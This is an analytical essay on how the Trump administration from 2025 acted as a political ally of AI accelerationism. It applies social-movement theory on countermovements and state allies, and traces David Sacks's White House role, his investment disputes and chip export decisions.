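# The Trump Administration as a Political Ally of AI Accelerationism from 2025

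## The two camps and the theory of allies in government

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, his administration shared many aims with accelerationism, the view that companies should develop and deploy artificial intelligence as fast as possible with few new rules. On his first day, Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. Over the next year, his officials wrote a national programme for building AI faster, tried to stop states from regulating it and publicly attacked people who warn of catastrophe. The opposing camp, the AI safety movement, consists of researchers, organisations, funders and advocates who seek to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, partly through rules on developers. In 2026, the administration moved somewhat towards this camp when it turned to reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

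Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied disputes in which two groups press opposite claims and a government leans towards one of them, including disputes over civil rights, abortion, guns and nuclear weapons. They have described fairly precisely what such a government can do for its allies. Their theory has had mixed results in tests, so anyone who applies it should say in advance what evidence would count against it.

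### Who wants what

The AI safety movement began as a small research scene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. The next year, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that was the forerunner of LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI gathered. Many of them were rationalists, who try to think clearly and correct their own biases, or effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay openly sympathetic to accelerationism, rich technologists supported this work for years much as a financier supports the arts.

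ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought the movement a public audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

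People in the movement disagree about how much to ask for. Some want development to stop, but most of the lobbying in Washington was for much milder measures, such as safety tests before release, reports to the government and outside audits. The big laboratories are partly inside the movement and partly among its targets, because executives who signed the extinction statement were also building the systems it warned about.

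Some accelerationists online call their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a jab at effective altruism. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and startup founder. Sympathisers soon included Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the largest investors in technology, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. The movement was much clearer about what it disliked than about its positive programme, a vague call to build things, compete and grow. Accelerationists argue that people learn what a technology does by using it, so caution in advance mostly throws away benefits. Many also suspect the large laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a regulated company, for example through rules that burden smaller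 rivals. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers", a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe.

The founders of e/acc repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, though they objected to fear as the main guide to innovation. They did not start out as a faction of the right. The New Atlantis reports a Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. The poll is a poor sample of a small online group, but it fits the founders' claim that the conflict between left and right had given way to one between growth and stagnation. A broader, less vocal camp of venture investors, technology companies, libertarians and developers who publish their models for anyone to use wanted much the same things from government, though many of them would never have put "e/acc" next to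 their names.

### The balance at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024 the AI safety movement had won a good deal from the executive branch but very little from Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute to test models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

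Abroad, the movement had the safety summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France was to host the next one in February 2025.

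Congress had written almost none of this into law. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, the institute existed at the Commerce Department's discretion, and the summit promises were voluntary.

California's Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have written such duties into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the models down, hire an outside auditor and take reasonable care against "critical harms". The bill defined these as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, for instance from a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, and the bill would have legally protected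 employees who reported dangers.

Both camps treated the bill as a test of strength. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it, and Bengio, Musk and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed it. After amendments it had asked for, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The opponents' best argument was that liability for harm might end the open publication of models, because developers can't control what strangers do with their copies. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and give the public false confidence.

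Newsom is a Democrat, and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill. So the industry and its accelerationist allies defeated the movement's most ambitious proposal before they had a president on their side. Anyone who credits their later victories to the administration has to account for this earlier one. Support for Trump in 2024 did not divide the camps neatly either. Andreessen backed him, but so did Musk, who had supported both the pause and the California bill.

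### Political opportunity

Political opportunity is the central concept for thinking about a change of government like this. It means the features of the political setting, outside a movement's control, that make its action more or less likely to succeed. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, traces the concept to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Eisinger found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open and partly closed. Open cities gave people easier ways to complain, while closed ones discouraged or suppressed dissent. In 1978, Charles Tilly generalised the finding into a curve, with little protest at either extreme of openness and most in between.

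Doug McAdam widened the idea in his 1982 book on the civil rights movement. He argued that black activism took off when outside conditions shifted: the Southern cotton economy collapsed, black families moved to Northern cities where their votes counted, and the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. In 1996 he reduced such conditions to four dimensions, which are the openness of political institutions, the stability of elite alignments, the presence of elite allies, and the state's capacity and inclination to repress. Openness means how easily a group can get a hearing. Stability matters because a quarrel among the powerful lets outsiders bargain with one side. Later writers divide the list slightly differently. Almeida (2019), for instance, counts changing electoral alignments separately.

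Trump's return changed several of these at once for accelerationists. Institutions that had listened mainly to their opponents had new leaders, some wealthy technologists had moved towards the Republicans, and the White House became a possible ally. Literal repression plays little part in disputes over AI rules, and the nearest equivalent is official pressure on critics and on companies that side with them.

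Meyer's review distinguishes opportunities to mobilise (to recruit, raise money, get people to act) from opportunities to influence policy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Meyer's research on American campaigns against nuclear weapons found that activists reached the widest audiences when policy looked most hostile and the ordinary routes of influence looked shut, which was also when they were least likely to get what they wanted. Visible activism was at its lowest when a president embraced their aims and invited them in. Policy influence and mobilisation therefore have to be measured separately, since accelerationists could be quiet under a friendly administration without being weak, and AI safety groups could campaign more without succeeding.

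### How opposing movements arise

A countermovement makes claims contrary to those of an existing movement and competes with it for influence. The standard account is a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. *Challenges of the Anti-Trump Movement* (Tarrow and Meyer, 2018) restates the three conditions that promote a countermovement's rise: the movement it opposes "shows signs of success", that movement's goals threaten the interests of some population, and political allies are available to help the opposition mobilise.

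Earlier scholars tended to assume that countermovements were conservative and resisted change. Most have dropped that assumption, and it would not fit this case, because accelerationists want a great deal of change and the AI safety movement wants to slow some of it. Here "counter" describes only the relation between the two camps, not which one is reactionary.

The safety movement did show signs of success, as the theory requires, but the timing fits only partly. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, before ChatGPT and either open letter, so the safety movement's public successes cannot explain e/acc's origin. They fit its growth in 2023 much better. Threatened interests are easy to find among companies facing compliance costs, investors whose returns depend on fast releases, and open developers who feared liability. The condition of having allies fits least well, because accelerationists had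 no presidential administration on their side until 2025, although they had sympathetic legislators in both parties and eventually a governor with a veto.

*Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus, 2011), a Czech-language review of the field, reports broad agreement that partial victories produce countermovements, while crushing ones do not because the losers see no hope of reversing them. The safety movement had only a partial victory at the end of 2024, with an executive order, a small institute and a lost bill. Meyer and Staggenborg argued that opposition is more likely to last if its leaders can present the dispute as one about larger values, a point that Simin Fadaee takes up in Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014). Accelerationists did this from the start, talking far more about progress and decline than about reporting thresholds.

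Meyer and Staggenborg expected conflicts between opposing movements to arise and persist more often in federal systems, where different levels of authority can compete, than in unitary ones. They reasoned that conflict grows when a state enables challengers without satisfying them. Tarrow and Meyer describe the American system as one in which movements easily find places to mobilise but rarely get control of policy, because so many institutions can block a decision. A movement that loses in the White House can still try Congress, the courts or California's state government.

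Samuel Peleg has disputed how much federalism contributes to conflicts between opposing movements. Vidomus recounts Peleg's study of Israel, a unitary state where the settler movement Gush Emunim and the peace movement Peace Now nonetheless opposed each other for a long time. Peleg concluded that a society's division over values matters more than the division of power among its institutions. The institutional explanation looks stronger for the American AI dispute, at least at its start, because in 2024 few voters had strong identities tied to AI policy, while the states were already writing laws.

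### What an ally in government can supply

A state ally is an official or public body that uses public authority to advance a movement's aims, for whatever reason. Clarence Lo wrote in 1982 that a government can direct resources to a movement, lend it legitimacy or provide it with leaders. In the AI case, it is more useful to divide this help into access, rules, legitimacy and pressure on opponents, because each works differently and has its own limits.

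Access means posts and meetings. A movement whose people hold office can draft the memo itself instead of persuading an official from outside. This is a large gain, but the movement loses it when those people leave. Most movements ultimately want rules, but accelerationists often wanted a rule removed, which is usually quicker than writing one. A president can remove some rules alone, but displacing state law with federal law, known as preemption, generally takes Congress.

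Legitimacy comes from official speech. In McAdam's account, statements by Presidents Kennedy and Johnson in favour of civil rights made activism respectable, and the Supreme Court's ruling on schools made black Americans feel that action might work. Speech of this kind changes who looks like a serious participant, even though it doesn't change the law. Officials can withdraw legitimacy from one side as easily as they grant it to the other.

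An ally in government can also put pressure on a movement's opponents. Vidomus summarises several models by Mayer Zald and Bert Useem of how movements, countermovements and authorities interact. In one, both sides compete for the state's resources but have little direct contact. In another, each side also tries to destroy its rival's resources. If only one side has an ally with public authority, this second kind of contest becomes far more dangerous for the other, because officials can investigate it, threaten its contracts or frighten its donors in ways no activist can.

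Some evidence suggests that allies help. In some of the tests Meyer tabulates, sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups influence policy in US cities, and a favourable party structure and allies increased membership of the Townsend clubs, which campaigned for old-age pensions. The evidence for some other parts of the theory is weaker.

The word "ally" describes what an official does but not why. A movement member in office shares the movement's beliefs and would presumably keep them even if they became a disadvantage. An official with separate aims, such as growth before an election, an advantage over China or the goodwill of donors, helps the movement because the same policy currently serves both. The two can look identical from outside for years, but the official with separate aims may stop helping when those aims conflict with the movement's. The movement also deserves less credit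 for that official's decisions, which might have been the same if the movement had never existed.

American parties offer many examples of the second sort. The Kennedy administration supported civil rights grudgingly. Tarrow and Meyer describe how the Republican Party, from the 1970s on, generally put the interests of business first, gave cultural conservatives rhetoric and judges, and took libertarians' support largely for granted. They saw Trump as a president who had few developed ideological positions and could reverse himself from one day to the next, but whose election let the Republican right pursue the deregulation it had long wanted. They were writing about his first term, and as declared students of the resistance to him, but the record they describe gives little reason to expect a principled commitment to accelerationism.

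### What the theory gets wrong

Critics have complained for decades that political opportunity can mean anything. William Gamson and Meyer, who are friendly to the concept, warned in 1996 that it might become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". Researchers kept adding variables and rarely dropped any. At worst, the argument is circular. Researchers infer from a movement's growth that there must have been an opportunity, then identify it as something that changed at about the right time. Goldstone (2004) started with how the spread of democratic institutions would affect what movements do, rather than with a checklist of opportunity factors.

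Circular reasoning is a real danger in studying the Trump administration, because almost anything that happened after January 2025 can be attributed to the new political setting. Defining the outcome first helps, as Meyer and Minkoff (2004) show in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*. They analysed civil rights protest, the founding of organisations and policy results, and their findings varied significantly with how broadly they defined opportunity.

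Wider tests have been mixed. Jeff Goodwin had a team of scholars read a hundred books on movements of every sort and code them for McAdam's dimensions. They found one or more of these in only 59. Reduced access to politics appeared important in at least a third of the cases where opportunity mattered at all, mostly in democracies, although the usual version of the theory would predict the opposite. Goodwin acknowledged that coders often disagreed, that some of the books predated the theory, and that the sample included hip-hop. A theory of political movements arguably need not explain hip-hop, but removing the cultural movements improved the score only slightly.

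Goodwin and James Jasper objected that the theory neglects activists' choices and the culture in which they make them. McAdam (1999), in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, conceded much of this. He argued that people act on a shift in the political setting only once they interpret it as an opportunity or a threat and come to see themselves as a group that can act. For example, saying that the civil rights movement grew out of the black churches of the South does not explain how ministers and congregations came to regard a church as a place for organising protest. Similarly, an election result did not oblige venture capitalists to see AI safety researchers as political enemies. Somebody had to make that case, and e/acc had been making it for over two years.

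McAdam also conceded that scholars had become preoccupied with opportunity and forgotten threat, though Tilly had originally given the two equal weight. Studies of student coalitions and of the armed Patriot militias in the United States both found that threat spurs people to organise, and Almeida (2010) describes unwanted public policies as an especially strong force pushing opposition groups into coalition. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate*, a 2018 study of US Senate voting, argues that protest also mobilises opposing voters when countermovement organisations persuade them that a victory for the protesters would threaten their interests. The musician Grimes gave accelerationists an early warning of this effect, telling e/acc's founders in a Twitter discussion that they were frightening people and would drive non-profits to agitate for regulation.

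Of these objections, threat most complicates the question of what an ally is worth. If helping one side also energises the other, the net effect could be small, or could even become negative after a few years. Threat also makes success harder to see, because a movement on the defensive may only limit what its opponents gain, without a visible event such as a bill signing.

### Is accelerationism a movement at all?

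A sceptic might say that accelerationism is really a lobby and doesn't need a sociological explanation. On this view, investors and companies wanted fewer rules and hired people to argue for that, while a few anonymous accounts posted jokes in support.

Whether accelerationism is a social movement depends on the definition. In 1977, John McCarthy and Zald defined a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favour some change, and a countermovement as a set opposed to it. Accelerationism easily meets this definition. Fadaee, in a chapter in Derichs and Fennert, also requires that people consciously act together for or against a change, with more organisation than a crowd and less than a bureaucracy. Interest groups, in that account, are more tightly organised and exist chiefly to influence public policy. By that standard, e/acc seems to barely qualify as a movement, and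 Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying looks like the work of an interest group. Accelerationists do badly on Tilly's stricter tests, which include a sustained campaign and public displays of numbers and commitment. The AI safety movement, much of which consists of salaried researchers, does only somewhat better with its open letters and small demonstrations.

A movement can be funded by elites and still count as a countermovement. Most scholars in Vidomus's review treat ties to elites as typical of countermovements and as a source of their advantage. Such ties also constrain them, because a company that answers to shareholders will not let its allies do anything too disruptive. Zald and Useem saw a way around this constraint: a loose, decentralised countermovement whose sponsors can publicly keep their distance. Accelerationism, with its many pseudonymous posters and the famous investors who add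 a tag to their names, comes close to that description.

The best evidence on whether industry interest is enough to explain such groups comes from research on climate politics. In *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, Furuta and Bromley (2025) tracked when organisations opposed to climate action appeared in more than 160 countries between 1990 and 2018. After controlling for oil income, emissions and industrial activity, they found that these organisations were more likely to appear where the state had built up extensive environmental policy. The organisations did not appear mainly where oil income, emissions or industrial activity were high, as they should have if economic interest were the whole explanation. Furuta and Bromley interpret this as a cultural reaction in which environmental rules gave scattered opponents, from free-market think tanks to sheep farmers,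 a common enemy and so a common identity.

That supports the idea that regulation itself can cause an opposing movement to form, but it deserves only limited weight here. The study measures whether any such organisation exists in a country, not how strong it is. In the United States, where most of these groups are, a decade of research does tie them to corporate and conservative money. The two explanations are also harder to separate in AI, since California had both the companies and the bill.

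Once two opposing movements exist, their resources affect how long each keeps growing. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (Laschever and Meyer, 2021) tracks 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer, and the gun rights groups depended far less on those fights and events. The two movements were therefore not roughly symmetrical, as theorists had assumed. Accelerationists had the backing of investors and companies before they had a president's support. The AI safety movement also had rich donors, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy, but far less money than an industry's revenue.

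It seems fair, then, to treat accelerationism as a countermovement with unusually heavy industry backing. That backing complicates the evidence of the movement's influence, because any decision that ordinary corporate lobbying would have produced anyway can be explained without the movement or its alliance with the administration.

### Three predictions

The theory yields three expectations about the years after January 2025 that could turn out false.

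The favoured side should gain most where its ally can act alone. A president can revoke orders, fill posts, direct agencies and give speeches without anyone's consent, but he cannot pass a statute or easily cancel a state's law. According to Tarrow and Meyer, Trump's first term followed this pattern: repeal of Barack Obama's health care law failed in the Senate, the ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries survived in the courts only after repeated revisions, and the president turned to rhetoric, executive rule-making and pardons. If the theory holds for AI, accelerationists should win quickly on executive orders and official language, and slowly or not at all on preemption of state laws. Either a sweeping victory in Congress or a failure to change policy inside the executive branch would count against this prediction.

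If the theory is right, the disfavoured side will mobilise and look for other allies. According to Meyer, well-established, mostly middle-class movements often turn to public campaigning only when officials exclude them, and the AI safety movement fits that description closely. Its likeliest new partners would be state legislators, members of Congress from both parties and groups with quite different complaints about AI. The prediction fails if the movement's organisations shrink, go quiet or adopt the administration's vocabulary to keep their access. Growth alone would be weak support, because AI was becoming more capable and more alarming over the same period, which would have brought in recruits under any president.

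Support should weaken when the ally's own interests diverge from the movement's. An administration that favours fast AI development for the sake of growth, national power or its donors has reason to change course if AI starts to threaten national security or frighten its voters. This prediction is the easiest to fit to events afterwards, because any loss of support can be attributed to "interests". A fair test has to identify the rival interest from evidence other than the policy change, and show that the interest came first. If the administration kept its accelerationist policy through a serious security scare, or when doing so clearly lost it votes, that would suggest that movement members in office mattered more than the ally's separate aims.

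## How accelerationists gained posts and access in the White House

A president can fill most White House posts without the Senate's consent, so accelerationists could be appointed early. Before taking office, Trump chose one venture capitalist to guide AI policy and another to advise on it. These posts gave them access to the president and a role in drafting his orders, but no power to issue rules or grant licences.

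### Money and promises in 2024

David Sacks did more than anyone to connect the Trump campaign with Silicon Valley's investors. He had worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and co-hosted a podcast, *All-In*, with three other investors. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), he became a major player in Republican politics in 2022, when he gave $1 million to a group supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, a former technology investor who had worked for Thiel. Sacks backed rivals of Trump early in the 2024 race, but in June 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Trump appeared on *All-In* two weeks later.

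Marc Andreessen is the clearest link between this money and effective accelerationism. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which blamed regulation for demoralising human ingenuity and called for faster development of technology, especially AI. He named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, as 404 Media recounts in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz said on their firm's podcast that they would support Trump. They objected to AI rules, but also to Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency companies and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. In October Horowitz announced that he would give money to Kamala Harris as well.

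That July, the Republican National Committee adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order. The platform, quoted in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* (McKenzie, 2024), said the order "hinders innovation and imposes Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI, and pledged to support development rooted in free speech and "Human Flourishing". The donors probably had little to do with this promise. Trump had told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel the order, six months before Sacks's fundraiser, and much of the platform's wording echoes conservative complaints about censorship that are older than e/acc. The donors' support is easier to connect with the jobs Trump gave out after the election.

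### The appointments

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar", a new position, on 5 December 2024, and said Sacks would also lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts. Sacks was to "guide policy" on both technologies and make America the clear leader in them. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, expected the job to give cryptocurrency advocates a direct line to the White House. Trump had campaigned heavily on crypto, and at the time AI looked like the smaller part of the job.

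Later that month Trump chose Michael Kratsios to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Sriram Krishnan to be its senior adviser on AI. Kratsios had worked for Thiel, served as the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then joined Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. His post required Senate confirmation, which he won in March 2025. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and his selection started a dispute among Trump's supporters over skilled immigration.

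The three men are not equally good evidence of an alliance with accelerationists. Trump might well have rehired Kratsios anyway, since Kratsios first served in government before e/acc existed. Krishnan came straight from the firm that had done most to fund and publicise the accelerationist cause. Sacks had raised the money, and his views also fit. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, sums up the agenda Sacks helped to build as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China as the main threat, ahead of any catastrophe AI might cause. Sacks comes closest of the three to being a member of the movement in office, although he had a lot of money invested in the same cause.

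### What a part-time czar could do

"Czar" is a nickname for a White House official who coordinates policy on one subject across departments, and the title carries no legal powers. Sacks could brief the president, arrange meetings between officials and executives, and draft plans and orders for Trump to sign. He helped draft the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme of July 2025. The departments controlled regulations, budgets and export licences, so he could change them only by persuading Trump or a cabinet secretary.

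Sacks's colleagues sometimes stopped him. He wanted *All-In* to host the July 2025 event at which Trump unveiled the plan, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host because she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the brand, The New York Times reported. Sacks's spokeswoman said that *All-In* lost money on the event and that the private reception in the sponsorship proposal never took place. His idea of a federal challenge to state AI laws also stalled the first few times he argued for it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Trump did not sign an order for such a challenge until December 2025.

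Sacks worked part-time and without pay, as he had requested. Before his appointment, he said on *All-In* that a "key man" clause in Craft's legal documents would probably rule out a full-time post, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. Such clauses protect a fund's investors if a named partner stops working on it.

The legal category of special government employee suited him. It covers people who perform temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Private employers may pay them even for time they spend on government work, which the law forbids for regular government employees. The Office of Government Ethics counts every day on which the person is paid or does more than trivial work.

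Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress doubted that Sacks was keeping to the 130-day limit. In a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published in September 2025, they calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit by 25 July. They asked for a list of his working days, and whether he had taken meetings or answered official emails from California. Craft had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. In March 2026, fourteen months after the inauguration, Sacks said he had used up his 130 days. If that count is right, the administration's chief adviser on AI worked an average of about two days a week in the role.

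### The dispute over his investments

Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they sell the assets or obtain a waiver. The White House said Sacks had stepped aside from such matters until he did one or the other. He and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency positions, and he was also giving up stakes in companies such as Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI.

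The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed a waiver for David Sacks's crypto interests on 5 March 2025. The Lever reported that it covered "particular matters of general applicability", which means rules for a whole industry rather than, for example, a contract with one company. A second waiver covered AI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June, while The New York Times dates both waivers to March.

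On 30 November 2025 the Times published an analysis of Sacks's disclosures. It counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings classed 438 of those as software or hardware firms, although the companies advertised AI products or had AI in their names. The White House said that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business in any material way, though many probably would. The Times concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally from policies he promoted. In one of the paper's examples, he worked to get Congress to pass a law on stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a constant price, while Craft owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, which works with stablecoin issuers and advertised how well it fitted the new rules.

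Sacks rejected all of this. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, called the conflict-of-interest narrative false and said that the stablecoin law gave BitGo no specific benefit. Sacks wrote on X that he and his staff had "debunked in detail" the reporters' accusations, as quoted in The Block's *David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims*. On his podcast he said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also pointed out that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The White House said that he had sold or begun to sell over 99 per cent of his potentially conflicting holdings.

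Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers" and worked "like a presidential pardon in advance". The ethics office's approval is also weaker support than it seems, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver. Shontell (2025), however, argued in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* that Sacks, worth an estimated $2 billion, was unlikely to have come to Washington to enrich himself. She thought some conflict of interest was probably worth accepting to get officials who understand the technology. Sacks told her that Washington's think-tank intellectuals did not understand how the industry works or how much their ideas might damage it.

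The filings omit the value of Sacks's remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, so outsiders cannot check either the allegation that he profited from the job or his claim that he lost money by it. His investments and his beliefs favoured the same policies, so it is very hard to say which motivated him. Some of his opponents care little about the question. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence, told NPR that his bigger problem was with Sacks's judgment.

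### Chip exports, from meeting to licence

Reporters have traced how access to the White House turned into policy on chip exports. Companies train and run advanced AI on specialised chips, most of them from Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added what became known as the diffusion rule. Under it, eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule was meant to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries, and to keep the largest data centres in America and allied countries.

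Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the government to drop the diffusion rule, which limited exports of AI chips. He and Sacks first met after Sacks joined the administration, and they became close that spring. Huang argued that export limits would push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. Sacks made a similar case in White House meetings, saying that America would beat China by flooding the world with its technology. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The same week, in the Middle East, Sacks struck a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia might make as much as $200 billion from the deal. Some White House officials feared that it would give China, which has close ties with the Emirates, access to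 the technology.

Sales to China itself took longer to win approval, and the China hawks, the officials and legislators who wanted strict limits, prevailed at first. In April 2025, when Sacks was already in the White House, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the earlier limits. The requirement effectively stopped its sale. Sacks argued inside the White House that such bans drove customers to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. In July, he and Huang made the argument to Trump in the Oval Office. According to The New York Times, Trump cleared Nvidia to sell to China before the meeting ended.

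Trump wanted something in return, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December he allowed exports of the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share, but he did not allow exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 set the terms, which included outside testing and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which made the permission to sell it less valuable to Nvidia.

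The hawks then turned to Congress. Mintz (2025), a law firm that tracks AI policy, wrote in September that the White House and Sacks were pushing back against bills to restrict chip exports to China. One of them, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers first. The Senate attached it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee voted by a large majority for a different bill, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

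Nvidia and AMD gained most from these export decisions, along with buyers in the Gulf and accelerationists who, like Sacks, defined winning as the whole world using American AI. Other companies racing to build AI gained less. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act because every chip that goes to China is one they cannot buy. The hawks still got three months without H20 sales and the exclusion of Blackwell. Several Republican senators had wanted the diffusion rule withdrawn anyway, because they thought it would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

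Sacks probably brought the July decision forward and gave Trump a national-security argument for it, but Trump seems unlikely to have refused Nvidia for long without him. Sacks clearly took part, and the July meeting comes as close as anything in his record to a decision made on the spot at his urging. But his presence in the White House had not prevented the April restriction. Nvidia also had other contacts in the administration, and a company spokeswoman said its main one on foreign chip sales was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Trump had his own reasons to allow the sales, too. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the H20 controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks with China, and Trump liked visible payments to the government, which the revenue shares provided.

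### The move to the advisory council

The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) records that Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 by Executive Order 14177. He appointed no members for over a year, then named the first thirteen on 25 March 2026, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs. The next day Sacks told Bloomberg that he had used up his 130 days as czar.

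Almost all the members of PCAST, the president's council of science and technology advisers, were current or former chief executives of technology companies. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell. Three investors also joined: Andreessen; David Friedberg, another *All-In* host; and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the fifteen people who served on the council were university scientists and two were chief executives. The first list included nobody from the AI safety movement, though the council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more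 appointments.

Observers immediately disagreed about what the change meant for Sacks. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* presented it as an expansion of his role and cited a senior White House adviser who said he would keep his duties as czar. An administration official told Mitchell (2026) that he would not keep them (*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Sacks said he could now make recommendations on a wider range of technology than AI. TechCrunch's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) judged that the move put him much further from the centre of power. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) noted that the move came two weeks after he had urged Trump to "declare victory and get out" of the war with Iran, but gave no evidence that the remark had caused the move.

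The move was hardly a promotion. Trump had already promised Sacks the council role in December 2024, so Sacks lost one of his two roles and kept the other, which carries only the power to recommend. The day limit does not fully explain the loss. It applies to any 365 consecutive days, so on a plain reading he would have regained some days as his earliest ones dropped out of that period, but he did not return to the post.

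The argument that he could now exert influence more freely rests on what he did next. Within days he endorsed Innovation Council Action, a new group that pledged $100 million for the midterm elections to support Trump's AI agenda. By early June, after he and industry leaders objected, Trump had weakened a plan to review new AI models before their release. In July, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to him, still described him as steering Trump's AI policy to the industry's benefit.

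### Sacks's standing at the end of 2026

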